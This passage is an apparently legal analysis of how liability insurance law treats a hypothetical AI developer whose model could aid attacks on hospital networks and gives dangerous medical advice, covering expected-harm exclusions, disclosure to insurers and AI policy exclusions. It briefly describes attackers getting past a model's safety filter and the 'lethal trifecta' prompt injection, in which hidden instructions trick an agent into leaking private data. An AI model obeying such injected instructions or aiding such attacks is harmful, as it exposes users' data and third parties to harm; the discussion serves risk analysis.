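The insurer can start with the ordinary meaning of "expected". A shop can expect 30 extra customers without being able to name them. In Shell, the judges quoted a dictionary that defines expecting something as looking forward to it with little reservation about its likelihood, which fairly describes how Larkfield's staff regarded the 30 injuries. The judges also asked about the kind of damage and said nothing about identifying victims. Shell would surely not have escaped the exclusion by showing that it didn't know whose well would be polluted.

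Carter Lake also supports the insurer's case for adding up small risks. The Eighth Circuit accepted that, after the first flood, the chance of another on any given day was only about 2%, but it held that the city had expected more floods because another was highly likely at some point. If the days are independent, a 2% daily chance comes to 84% over three months and more than 99.9% over a year. An insurer will argue that a court can add up the risk across an AI model's users in the same way.

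Larkfield's answer begins with tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats people as intending a result if they know that it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. Taken literally, that would make most large companies intentional wrongdoers. Comment e to section 1 therefore limits the rule to people who know that harm is substantially certain to reach a particular victim, or someone in a small group of potential victims in one area. Its examples include a railway that can be sure some people will be hurt over the years and a knife manufacturer that can predict that some customers will cut themselves, neither of which intends the injuries.

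The comment concerns tort liability, not insurance coverage, and an insurer will point out that the exclusion applies to injuries that are expected *or* intended. But the court in Shell treated expectation and intent as closely related. It relied on the Institute's earlier definition of intent and observed that "substantial certainty" in that definition means much the same as "expect" in everyday speech. If so, a sensible limit on substantial certainty should also apply to expectation. Courts don't have to accept this inference, but it is reasonable.

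Larkfield would have a stronger argument if it applied the supermarket comparison from the known-loss rule to its own growth. Suppose the model and safeguards stay the same and only the number of users changes.

| Users | Expected serious injuries a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 300 million | 30 | Practically 100% |

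If coverage depends on the total, Larkfield has cover while it is small and loses it when it grows, even though it is no less careful. An injured user of a popular model would then be less likely to find the company insured than an injured user of an unpopular one. In California, section 533 would even forbid insurers from covering carmakers and hospital chains for injuries that those businesses could predict in the same way. Neither insurers nor policyholders are likely to understand a liability policy this way. Insurers already handle small, predictable losses with a simpler tool, the deductible, which is the amount the insured pays before the insurer pays anything.

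The arithmetic in Carter Lake is also of limited use to the insurer because the court added up the chances of a flood in the same basement over time. By the end of a year, the Mecsejis were almost certain to have another flood, whereas a Larkfield user who stays for a year still has only a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury. Carter Lake therefore doesn't require a court to add up the risks to different users.

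Larkfield should therefore still be covered for Finding B in New York and Hawaii, where courts require near certainty about the harm that happened. It should probably be covered in California too, though the lead paint case makes that less certain. Iowa is the hardest of the four to predict, because a court there could consider what Larkfield ought to have known as well as what it believed.

The insurer's case would be much stronger if Larkfield knew about a specific fault and left it alone. Suppose both of the injured users in Finding C had asked about the same heart drug, and the model had told both that ten times the maximum dose was safe. If Larkfield then released the model everywhere without correcting the error, its position would be much like Carter Lake's after the first flood, because it would know the cause, have a cheap remedy, and be nearly sure that more people would ask that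 question. The 30 injuries a year in Finding B are different if they are what remains after staff have fixed every fault they could find.

The same reasoning applies after release. If Larkfield first learned of the model's answer about the heart drug in March 2027, injuries in February would still be unexpected. Injuries in May might be expected if the model was still giving the same answer. How quickly Larkfield could reasonably have fixed it would matter a great deal.

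The other change is to make the group of potential victims small. Suppose Larkfield supplied a version of the model to one clinic to set doses for 200 patients, knowing from its tests that about one dose in ten would be dangerous. It should expect about 20 patients to receive a dangerous dose, though each patient's chance is only 10%. Larkfield should not get cover just because no individual patient was likely to be injured. The Institute's comment allows a court to infer intent when the potential victims are a small group in one place, even if nobody knows which of them will be hurt.

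### The hospital attack and the safeguards against it

Finding A is much easier. Neither a loss above $500 million (a 0.5% chance per year) nor a break-in at an important target (a 4.9% chance) is "highly likely", let alone practically certain.

The answer would be the same even if the staff's estimate of 0.05 break-ins a year were far too low. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance of at least one break-in within a year would still be only 39%. The rate would have to be about fourteen times higher for a break-in to be more likely than not. Larkfield did expect about 20 serious attempts a year to misuse the model, but the exclusion applies to expected injury, not expected attempts.

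A warning about one user would not automatically change this either. In the earlier example of 2,000 flagged accounts and one killing, a flag meant only a 0.05% chance that the user would kill someone. Larkfield would need to have known something much more specific, such as a date and a named target, before a court could fairly say it had expected the attack.

Larkfield's safeguards will come up in any dispute about Finding A, and each side can use them. The insurer will argue, correctly, that nobody builds a filter against hospital attacks without foreseeing them. But the filter proves only that Larkfield thought an attack was possible, and even under the broad test in Carter Lake, an injury is not expected just because it could happen.

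Larkfield will say that it released the model because it believed the safeguards would work, and its own figures support this. They imply an average of one break-in a year without safeguards, and a 63% chance of at least one. The safeguards reduce that chance to 4.9%, so an insurer can't plausibly argue that an attack was highly likely, as it could have without them.

The Eighth Circuit treated safeguards in much the same way. It thought another flood was substantially probable unless the city replaced the equipment or fitted an alarm. The city waited until January 1976, after the sixth flood, to fit an alarm that rang in the police station whenever the pumps stopped. The pumps stopped several more times after that, but staff restarted them before anything backed up.

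A safeguard does much less to help a developer's case for coverage if staff know it is weak. Suppose that Larkfield's tests had shown half of all serious attempts getting past the filter, and executives had released the model anyway. The expected number of break-ins would be 0.5 a year, with a 39% chance of at least one. Larkfield would probably still win in California, Hawaii and New York, but the outcome would be less certain before a jury applying the Carter Lake test. Larkfield's position would be worse if the executives had switched off a working filter because customers found it annoying. The insurer could then show that they knowingly chose a 63% chance of at least one break-in a year.

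Courts also differ on coverage when a safeguard fails. In California, Larkfield is covered if its staff honestly believed that the filter worked, even if they tested it carelessly. In Iowa, an honest belief isn't enough if a sensible developer would have discovered the weakness. Larkfield therefore has a reason to test the filter properly whichever state's law applies. A good result is the best evidence that it did not expect the harm, and if the test reveals a weakness, Larkfield has time to fix it before release.

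### What lawyers say about chatbot injuries

Lawyers have begun applying the exclusion to cases involving real chatbots. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2025) discusses lawsuits over "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions and other breaks from reality that some people blame on long conversations with a chatbot. In one suit, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had drawn him into manipulative and sexual conversations. A federal judge allowed her case to proceed in May 2025.

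The three lawyers think that for most AI companies these injuries are accidents, neither expected nor intended, because the best-known chatbots have extensive guardrails and may refuse to take part in the kind of conversation that people blame for the harm. Larkfield would make the same argument about its own safeguards. The argument is more persuasive coming from these lawyers because they work at Wiley Rein, a firm known for representing insurers, which benefit from a broad exclusion.

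They are more doubtful about companies that build their own apps on someone else's model, particularly for children, elderly people or patients in mental-health treatment. If such an app is designed above all to keep people talking, they think its design and guardrails may be relevant to whether the injury was expected. This would matter most in states that use an objective test. They say an insurer may need even more proof where courts ask what the company actually believed. They also predict that insurers will struggle to get the evidence, because developers regard their training records as confidential. A system card would give an insurer some evidence, but the most useful material would still be in internal files.

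Ryan and colleagues raise two other issues that could defeat a claim even if nobody expected the injury. A general liability policy covers "bodily injury", and courts disagree about whether a purely mental illness counts. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted emotional distress in 2011, while some other courts require evidence of physical effects. There is much less doubt that a suicide or a murder counts. Many policies also exclude harm from professional services, such as medical advice. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2018 federal appeals decision suggesting that a service can be professional even when it was a machine that failed. The injuries in Finding B include harm from bad medical advice, so for those injuries this exclusion could be a bigger threat to Larkfield than the argument about what it expected.

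The article appeared in November 2025, three months before Meta lost its defence funding. Since the Delaware Superior Court's ruling, an insurer using California law may prefer to argue only that there was no accident, and not address whether the harm was expected.

In the same case, Meta's counsel told the judge that "we didn't anticipate that that content would lead to the bodily injuries". A social media company can at least try this argument, but a frontier developer whose release memo forecasts 30 injuries a year cannot. Its lawyers would do better to admit that it foresaw some injuries and prove how small the risk was to the person suing.

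## Checking what the developer told its insurer

A developer can win every argument so far and still be paid nothing because it withheld information when it bought the policy. Larkfield had all three findings on file when it arranged its 2027 cover. If it misstated or left out something important, its insurers may be able to rescind the policies. Rescission cancels cover from the start for every claim, including those unrelated to the misstatement or omission.

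### False statements and silence

A false statement in an application is a misrepresentation, and leaving out something the applicant should have mentioned is concealment. It would be misrepresentation for Larkfield to tell its insurer that no user had reported an injury, and concealment to describe its business without mentioning the two injury reports in Finding C.

California is strict about both concealment and false statements. The California Insurance Code's *Article 1. Concealment* (2010), whose wording dates from 1935, lets an insurer rescind a policy over concealment "whether intentional or unintentional". Section 359 of the same code lets it rescind over a representation that is false on a material point. In *Mitchell v. United National Insurance* (2005), the California Court of Appeal held that a negligent or unintentional misstatement in an application was enough to rescind a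 fire policy. In many other states, a business usually doesn't have to volunteer a fact that the insurer didn't ask about, unless keeping quiet amounts to fraud.

Section 359 also applies to promises. If Larkfield told its insurer that its filter against network attacks would stay on, and then switched it off in June, the insurer could rescind the policy from June.

The misstated or missing fact has to be material. Under section 334, that depends on how the fact would probably have affected the insurer's view of the risk or the questions it asked, not on what happened later. Suppose Larkfield concealed Finding A, that its model can attack computer networks, and a user then sued over dangerous medical advice. The insurer could rescind over that finding even though it had nothing to do with the injury, but would normally have to return the premium. *Rescission of Insurance Policies*, a legal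 handbook chapter, warns that an insurer that rescinds without enough evidence may be sued for its own misconduct.

### What an applicant can leave out

Under section 333, an applicant need not volunteer what the insurer knows or ought to know if it takes ordinary care. Section 335 adds that each side must know the general causes of loss that both can investigate equally well.

These exceptions go back to *Carter v. Boehm* (1766), an English case about a fort on Sumatra. Its governor insured it against capture by a foreign enemy, and the French took it. The insurer refused to pay because the governor had not revealed how weak the fort was or how likely the French were to attack. Lord Mansfield ruled for the governor because an underwriter in London could judge the course of the war for himself. The underwriter had also known that he was insuring the governor of a distant fort and had not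 asked about its condition.

A frontier developer is in a similar position to the governor. Its liability insurer knows what the developer makes and can read about the dangers in the news. But the exceptions in section 333 no longer apply once the insurer asks a question.

Another exception, section 339, lets either side withhold "information of his own judgment" even when asked for it directly. Larkfield's test results and the two reports of injured users are facts. Its 0.5% estimate of a major attack is a judgment, and so, arguably, is the forecast in Finding B of about 30 serious injuries a year. Larkfield could therefore decline to give either figure in California. An insurer would answer that the release memo is itself a fact, since executives read it and acted on it. Section 339 also would not protect Larkfield if it misstated its judgment, for example by telling its insurer that it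 expected no injuries.

### The British alternative

The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make "a fair presentation of the risk" before it buys or renews a policy. The business can do this by disclosing every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough information to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions.

The Act defines a company's knowledge more narrowly than the ordinary American rule does. A company knows only what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, but it also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search would reveal. Larkfield's risk manager would therefore have to ask the evaluation team for its results. A manager who suspected bad news and deliberately avoided confirming it would count as knowing it.

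Disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, this requirement targets "data dumps", in which an applicant overwhelms the insurer with undigested information, and presentations that are too brief or cryptic. Sending Larkfield's insurer 50,000 pages of test logs would not be a fair presentation.

The biggest difference from California is in the remedy. The insurer first has to show that it would have refused the business, or offered different terms, if it had known the truth. *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, a schedule to the Act, then sets out a range of consequences. If the insurer would have charged more, it pays only a percentage of the claim:

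*percentage paid = premium actually charged ÷ premium it would have charged × 100*

In an example from the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 may cut the claim by a third.

Suppose that Larkfield's insurers charged $6 million for the full $300 million of cover, knowing nothing of its findings. If they had known, they would have added $1.5 million for Finding A and $3 million for the three claims a year expected from Finding B, making $10.5 million. A hospital attack then uses up the whole $300 million. Treating the layers of insurance as one insurer, and assuming that the omission was material, the outcomes would be:

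| If Larkfield had disclosed everything, the insurer would have | Payment under the UK Act | Payment in California after rescission |
|---|---|---|
| Charged $10.5 million | 57% of the claim, about $171 million | Nothing |
| Charged $6 million but excluded cyberattacks | Nothing, though cover for medical advice continues | Nothing, and cover for medical advice ends too |
| Refused to sell the policy | Nothing, and the insurer returns the premium | Nothing, and the insurer normally returns the premium |

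The UK column applies only to breaches that were neither deliberate nor reckless. If Larkfield had kept quiet deliberately, or had not cared whether it was making a fair presentation, a British insurer could refuse every claim and keep the premium. The insurer would have to prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless. An innocent oversight reduces the policyholder's cover only to what its premium would have bought if it had made a fair presentation.

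### Whether a published system card counts as telling the insurer

Larkfield publishes a system card, its main safety document, which its insurer may never have read. Larkfield's best argument, under section 333, is that the card is free and easy to find, so an insurer that sells $300 million of cover to an AI developer without reading it has not taken ordinary care. In Britain, Larkfield would rely on the rule that an insurer is presumed to know what others selling that kind of insurance to that industry would reasonably be expected to know.

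The insurer's best argument is that a system card does not give it the information it needs. Cards can run to hundreds of pages, and developers write them largely for researchers. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, argued in June 2026 that current evaluation methods were not developed for underwriting and tend to favour measured performance over behaviour in real conditions (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). A card might show that Larkfield's model can break into a practice network without showing how often criminals will succeed with it. The insurer can add that, under the British Act, it *knows* only what the people who decided to sell the policy know. According to the Act's official notes, an underwriter's insight into an industry may also reasonably be limited to matters relevant to the type of insurance.

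Larkfield should win this argument if its insurer didn't ask about the danger and the card states it clearly, because the insurer could have found it in an afternoon. Larkfield should lose on anything the card leaves out, such as the two injury reports. If the insurer did ask, having published the card doesn't do much to excuse a wrong answer from Larkfield.

Larkfield's argument would also be weaker if it released a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders cannot easily check what a developer says about a model released this way. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, said that a model that cannot be independently evaluated "cannot be meaningfully priced", according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. An insurer could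 still ask to see the developer's tests, but it would be hard to argue that both sides had equal access to information about the risk.

### When the internal results are worse

Suppose Larkfield's card reports that its safeguards stop 19 out of 20 serious attempts at a network attack. In December, after publication but before the policy begins, staff find a new way around the filter, and half of all attempts now succeed. Any insurer would consider this change material, because by the staff's own method the yearly chance of a loss above $500 million rises from 0.5% to about 5%, and the insurers' expected share rises from $1.5 million to nearly $15 million.

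If Larkfield had sent the card with its application, the insurer would call the old figure a misrepresentation. If the insurer had found the card on its own, it would argue that Larkfield's silence about the December test was concealment, since nobody outside the company could have discovered the result. It would also argue that a reassuring card is worse than no card, because it gives the insurer a reason to stop asking questions.

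Larkfield's best reply is that the card described the model as it was tested on a certain date. Different tests often give different results, and section 339 lets Larkfield withhold its judgment about which to trust. This reply is good if the worse result came from a version of the model that nobody outside the company could use, but it fails if staff believed the December result and knew that it applied to the product on sale.

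Developers sometimes have good reason not to publish a result that would help an attacker. Larkfield can still tell its insurer that unpublished results exist and offer to show them in confidence. Under section 336, an insurer can waive its right to be told a fact by failing to ask about it, if other facts it was given distinctly imply it. The British rule about giving an insurer enough information to prompt further questions works in much the same way.

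### Exclusions for what the insured already knew

Rescission voids the whole policy, whereas the prior-knowledge exclusion in many claims-made policies excludes only claims arising from facts the insured already knew. Without this exclusion, a company could make a serious mistake, realise that a lawsuit was coming and buy cover before the victim sued. Some general liability policies are also claims-made, so the exclusion can apply to them too.

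A typical exclusion applies if the insured knew of an act or circumstance and could reasonably have foreseen that it might lead to a claim. New York's highest court applied one in *Executive Risk Indemnity v. Pepper Hamilton* (2009), although nobody had yet proved that the insured law firm had done anything wrong. The firm had worked for a student-loan company that was making payments on loans itself, which hid how many students had defaulted. The firm's lawyers learned of this before its new insurance began. The company collapsed, and people who had lost money sued the firm. The court asked first what the lawyers knew, and then whether a reasonable lawyer who knew it would have foreseen a claim.

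Under that two-part test, a developer can lose cover for failing to draw the obvious conclusion from tests it ran, but not for failing to run a test.

The exclusion requires much less certainty than the rules on known losses and expected harm. A claim only has to be reasonably foreseeable, and Larkfield has a 95% chance of paying at least one claim a year under Finding B. Even Finding A, with one successful evasion of the safeguards expected each year, might be enough if a court read the words literally. But that reading would make a claims-made policy nearly worthless, since any hospital or carmaker can foresee claims. Larkfield would argue for the more sensible reading, that the exclusion concerns particular events, such as the two injuries in Finding C, and not the ordinary risks of its business. The insurer would answer that later users' claims arise from the same fact, that the model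 gives dangerous advice. If both injured users had received the same wrong answer about the same drug, the insurer would probably be right about anyone else who received it.

It also matters whose knowledge triggers the exclusion. If it applies to what "any insured" knew and the policy insures every employee, one tester's private worry could remove cover for the whole company. Companies therefore negotiate severability clauses, which stop one person's knowledge from counting against the others. Even with these clauses, the knowledge of the chief executive, the finance chief or whoever signed the application often still counts as the company's. A clause that covers only exclusions may not stop the insurer from rescinding the whole policy over a false application, so a developer needs severability for both exclusions and rescission. At Larkfield, severability would help an executive who had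 never heard of the findings but not the company, because its senior executives had read Findings A and B.

### What insurers ask now

Insurers have begun to ask about AI, though mostly about how much of it a business sells. Admiral, which insures technology companies, asks applicants for professional and general liability cover what share of their revenue comes from AI software, what the most likely result would be if their product failed, and whether they test all software before deployment. Philadelphia Indemnity also asks for AI revenue, and whether the applicant uses generative AI to produce original content, but Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* points out that it doesn't define AI. The *Insurance Underwriting Application*, an online form headed "AI Software" that names no insurer, goes further and requires applicants to state whether they build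 their own models and whether customers can retrain them.

Neither Admiral nor At-Bay, an insurer that specialises in cyber and technology risks, asks for the results of dangerous-capability tests. At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has 38 questions, none of which mentions AI. A developer the size of Larkfield would probably negotiate with underwriters through a broker and face harder questions. Some insurers now cover businesses only if they disclose how they use and govern AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

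Other insurers ask for very little information. Testudo, which covers businesses that use generative AI, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that it can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer. If Larkfield's insurer had worked that way, it would struggle to complain later that Larkfield hadn't volunteered what was already in the system card.

The general questions at the end of an application form are riskier for a developer than the questions about AI. At-Bay asks whether the applicant knows of any fact or circumstance that "reasonably could give rise to" a claim. At-Bay's *Technology and Cyber Renewal Application* (2026) extends this question to "any person proposed for this insurance", so a developer may have to ask everyone the policy would insure before it can truthfully answer "no". Chubb's *DigiTech ERM New Business Application* asks about actual or potential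 incidents in the past three years. Admiral's general liability question is the broadest because it covers any "defect or suspected defect in any product" that may result in a claim.

### Three ways for Larkfield to answer

Suppose Larkfield's risk manager has to answer Admiral's question in December 2026.

The safest answer is "yes", followed by all three findings. The risk manager would give the dates of the two injuries, the forecast of 30 a year with its range of 4 to 108, the cyberattack test results and the 0.5% estimate. The insurer could then hardly rescind the policy. It could raise the price, exclude cyberattacks or refuse to sell, and it might exclude claims from any circumstance named in the answer. Larkfield should insist that this last exclusion name only the two incidents. Excluding those would cost it little, since the injuries happened in 2026 and belong under its 2026 policy,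 but an exclusion covering everyone who later received dangerous advice would cost it a great deal. The victims' lawyers may also obtain the answer, but they would probably obtain the release memo anyway.

Writing "see our system card" discloses only what is in the card. Suppose the card reports the cyberattack tests and warns that the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, but doesn't mention the two injuries or the forecast. The insurer then knows about Finding A and part of Finding B, but not Finding C. Larkfield could argue that the warning should have prompted the insurer to ask whether anyone had been hurt. That argument has some force in Britain and under section 336. But the insurer asked about known incidents, and the risk manager knew of two. At-Bay's form also makes every document an applicant supplies part of the application, so with a form like that Larkfield would be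 vouching for everything in the card.

Finding C alone makes the answer "no" false, because two people with serious injuries may well claim. Larkfield could defend the answer on the other findings by arguing that Admiral asked about incidents and defects, while the ability to attack networks is something the model can do. It would have more trouble with the medical advice. To show that those injuries were accidents under California law, Larkfield would compare the bad advice to a faulty door that its supplier did not design to fail. After calling the advice a defect in that dispute, it could not easily deny that it had suspected a defect in December.

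A "no" on the application might go unnoticed for years, because an insurer has little reason to check it against a developer's internal files until somebody makes a large claim. If the claim followed a hospital attack in California, Larkfield could lose all $300 million of cover because of two injury reports unrelated to the attack.

An answer that was true when given may also need correcting later. If the risk manager had signed in October, before the injury reports arrived, "no" would have been a fair answer on Finding C. At-Bay requires applicants to report any change before the policy begins, so a risk manager who had used its form would have had to correct the answer in November. Admiral also requires policyholders to report material changes to their operations during the policy year. Larkfield went from 60 million users in a few countries to a worldwide release in January, and it would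 be unwise to assume its insurer already knew.

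## Choosing insurance that still pays after a hazard is known

Even if Larkfield answers its insurer's questions honestly and is sold a policy, a one-page AI exclusion added to that policy can remove the cover it needs most. The exclusion applies whether or not anybody foresaw the harm, so the insurer doesn't need to argue about whether it was an accident, a known loss or expected. Policy wording can also help the buyer. Drug makers know from their trials that some patients will be hurt, and some of them buy cover that leaves the forecast injuries with the company but pays if the number is vastly larger.

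### Exclusions for generative AI

Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses" such as text, images or code. Larkfield's model fits this definition, which Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* traces to government sources and a body of state insurance regulators.

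| Form | What it excludes | Effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Probably no cover for the hospital attack (Finding A) or dangerous medical advice (Finding B) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation | Cover for both findings survives |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under a separate policy for product claims | Probably no cover for either finding under that policy |

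None of the three forms refers to what the insured knew, expected or intended, so a developer that never tested its model would lose as much cover as one that had predicted every injury.

An insurer could easily apply CG 40 47 to Finding B, because the model itself gives the advice. After a hospital attack, Larkfield could argue that the loss arose out of a criminal's decision, not AI, but it would probably lose that argument if the criminal used the model to write the code. The law firm Shumaker warns in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect, and that AI need not be the only cause of the loss.

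A developer whose policy lacks these forms can try to cite their existence as evidence that the policy covers AI injuries. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives this argument some support, noting that adding one of the forms will generally reduce coverage because the standard form did not specifically exclude AI before. But the same analysis also helps insurers, since it describes AI as a risk that the standard form's drafters never contemplated and the exclusions as a way to clarify their intent. Larkfield has the stronger argument, because courts generally interpret the words of a policy, and the older wording has no exception for AI.

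W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader clause for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints it in full. The clause excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, so a plaintiff's allegation that AI was involved may be enough to remove cover. Berkley defines AI to include software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, as well as generative systems.

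Berkley's clause also applies whether or not the developer knew of the hazard. It excludes claims over the company's statements about AI, including any "assessment or evaluation" of the threats that AI poses to its own business. If Larkfield's shareholders sued because its system card had made the model sound safer than it was, its directors would probably have no cover under a policy with this clause. The clause also excludes claims arising from a demand that the company investigate AI risks, and a letter from a state attorney general could count as such a demand.

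Other insurers have written their own versions. According to the law blog Policyholder Pulse, Hamilton Insurance Group has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI and named ChatGPT as an example. Some definitions are careless. The Insurer (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". An accounting firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails might successfully challenge a definition like that in court. A challenge would help Larkfield much less, because any sensible definition of AI would include a frontier model.

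### Negotiating an exclusion away

These exclusions are optional, and insurers will sometimes change or drop them. In *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, the law firm Jones Day advises buyers to ask insurers to remove the exclusion or narrow it with exceptions for incidental use, negligence, bodily injury or property damage. Larkfield's whole business is AI, so an exception for incidental use would not help it, but one for bodily injury and property damage would restore the cover it needs for both findings. An insurer that agreed to this would be accepting almost all the risk it had added the exclusion to avoid, so it would want a much higher premium.

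Small differences in an exclusion's wording matter more to an AI developer than to most buyers. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy exclusion that applies to claims involving the use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". The firm calls it incredibly broad, and for most businesses it is. But if a stranger uses Larkfield's model to attack a hospital, Larkfield can argue that the attacker, not Larkfield, used the AI. The insurer would reply that Larkfield was running the model on its own computers, and Larkfield might lose. CG 40 47 applies no matter who used the AI, so Larkfield could not make that argument under it.

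### How many exclusions regulators have approved

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. By April 2026, regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to reporting by The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS also counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

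An insurer with approval to use an exclusion may choose not to. AIG obtained approval but has said it has no current plans to use it. The figure is also a poor guide for Larkfield because very large or unusual risks often go to specialist, London or Bermuda insurers, which mostly do not need a state's approval for their wording. Those insurers can exclude AI without the exclusion appearing in a regulator's files.

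The exclusions apply to the part of the market that had been most open to AI claims. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. According to CSIS, the association rated 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. The 13 included bodily injury and property damage from defective AI under general and product liability policies, which is the cover that CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 remove.

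### What frontier developers hold

OpenAI has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is a large policy for AI insurance, but Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for that settlement.

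Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus on October 26, 2026, and risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

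Capacity is the money insurers are willing to risk, and it can fall short regardless of what the developer knew. An insurer can accept that a catastrophe would be an accident and still refuse to cover more than a few hundred million dollars.

The filing could still matter in a dispute over what Anthropic knew. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could give malicious people useful help in pursuing dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail. An insurer could cite this as evidence that Anthropic knew of the hazard, though it is only a general warning, and Anthropic could cite it to show that it had not concealed the risk.

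Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for years. The owner can choose any policy wording, so it could leave out an AI exclusion, and the captive can pass part of the risk to outside insurers. CSIS describes a captive as "a balance sheet partition", and any loss the captive keeps comes out of the owner's money, as it would without insurance.

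### Specialist AI policies

As older policies drop AI, a few insurers have started selling policies written for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which backs a seller's promise to customers about how well a model will perform. Armilla's liability policy, launched in April 2025, now offers up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo began selling in January 2026. It scans American lawsuits to see where AI claims arise, then works with customers to lower their risk (Ross, 2026).

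These policies are small by a frontier developer's standards. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The policies also suit businesses that use or sell AI tools better than they suit the companies that trained the underlying models. If one frontier model developed a fault, thousands of businesses might claim at once, and an insurer that had covered many of them could not rely on premiums from its unaffected customers to pay the claims.

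Insurers seldom publish the full wording of these policies, so how they treat a failure found in testing can only be inferred from how each product works. Munich Re's approach suits a known failure best. Suppose a company's tests show that its document scanner reads 97% of forms correctly. The company promises customers at least 95% accuracy, and the insurer pays if actual performance falls below that. The known 3% error rate doesn't undermine the cover because both sides used it to set the promise. According to CSIS, Munich Re has done something similar for an AI mortgage-screening tool, and did its own evaluation of the tool before insuring its performance.

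Liability policies such as AIUC's or Armilla's have no agreed error rate of this kind, so a buyer with a bad test result faces the same choice about disclosure as Larkfield's risk manager did. Shumaker expects underwriters to ask more often about testing and monitoring, and advises buyers to check which controls are conditions of cover. Such a condition could put Larkfield's cover at risk if a faulty update switched off a filter it had promised to maintain.

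### Sorting 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map this whole market in May 2026. They paired 55 ways that AI can go wrong, mostly from catalogues of security threats, with a total of 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs, using insurers' public statements.

| Position of the product on the threat | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
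|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover it | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% figure overstates how much cover the market offers. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, whatever the contract would say, and they call the result an upper bound. They also counted exclusions cautiously, recording ISO's three forms, which they treated as one product, as excluding only three of the 55 threats. They acknowledge that a literal reading would exclude far more. If the forms excluded all 55, and the other 52 combinations are now blank, the share of positions that claim cover would fall to about 47% and the share that exclude would rise to about 28%.

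The results vary widely by product. AIUC claims to insure 44 of the threats and Munich Re claims to insure only 12 under its performance cover, while Berkley's broad clause excludes 39. False or invented output, the nearest threat to Finding B, is one of the best covered, with claimed coverage from eight products. The study is less informative about Finding A, because catalogues of security threats mostly concern attacks on AI systems, not attacks that criminals carry out using AI.

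One of the threats closely resembles a documented hazard. An AI agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out can be tricked by hidden instructions into leaking that data. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of features the lethal trifecta. Anyone building such an agent can recognize the weakness from its design. No product in the study clearly covers or excludes this threat. Leung and colleagues think the buyer should first remove one of the three features, and that insurers should consider the design when deciding whom to insure. They do not rule out covering the resulting losses.

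### How drug makers insure side effects they have already found

A drug maker is in much the same position as Larkfield with Finding B. It tests a product, measures how often it hurts people and sells it anyway because it helps many more. Suppose a drug damages the liver in three of 3,000 trial patients, and 100,000 people will take it next year. The company should expect about 100 cases. It puts the risk on the label and has good reason to budget for the claims as a cost of selling the drug.

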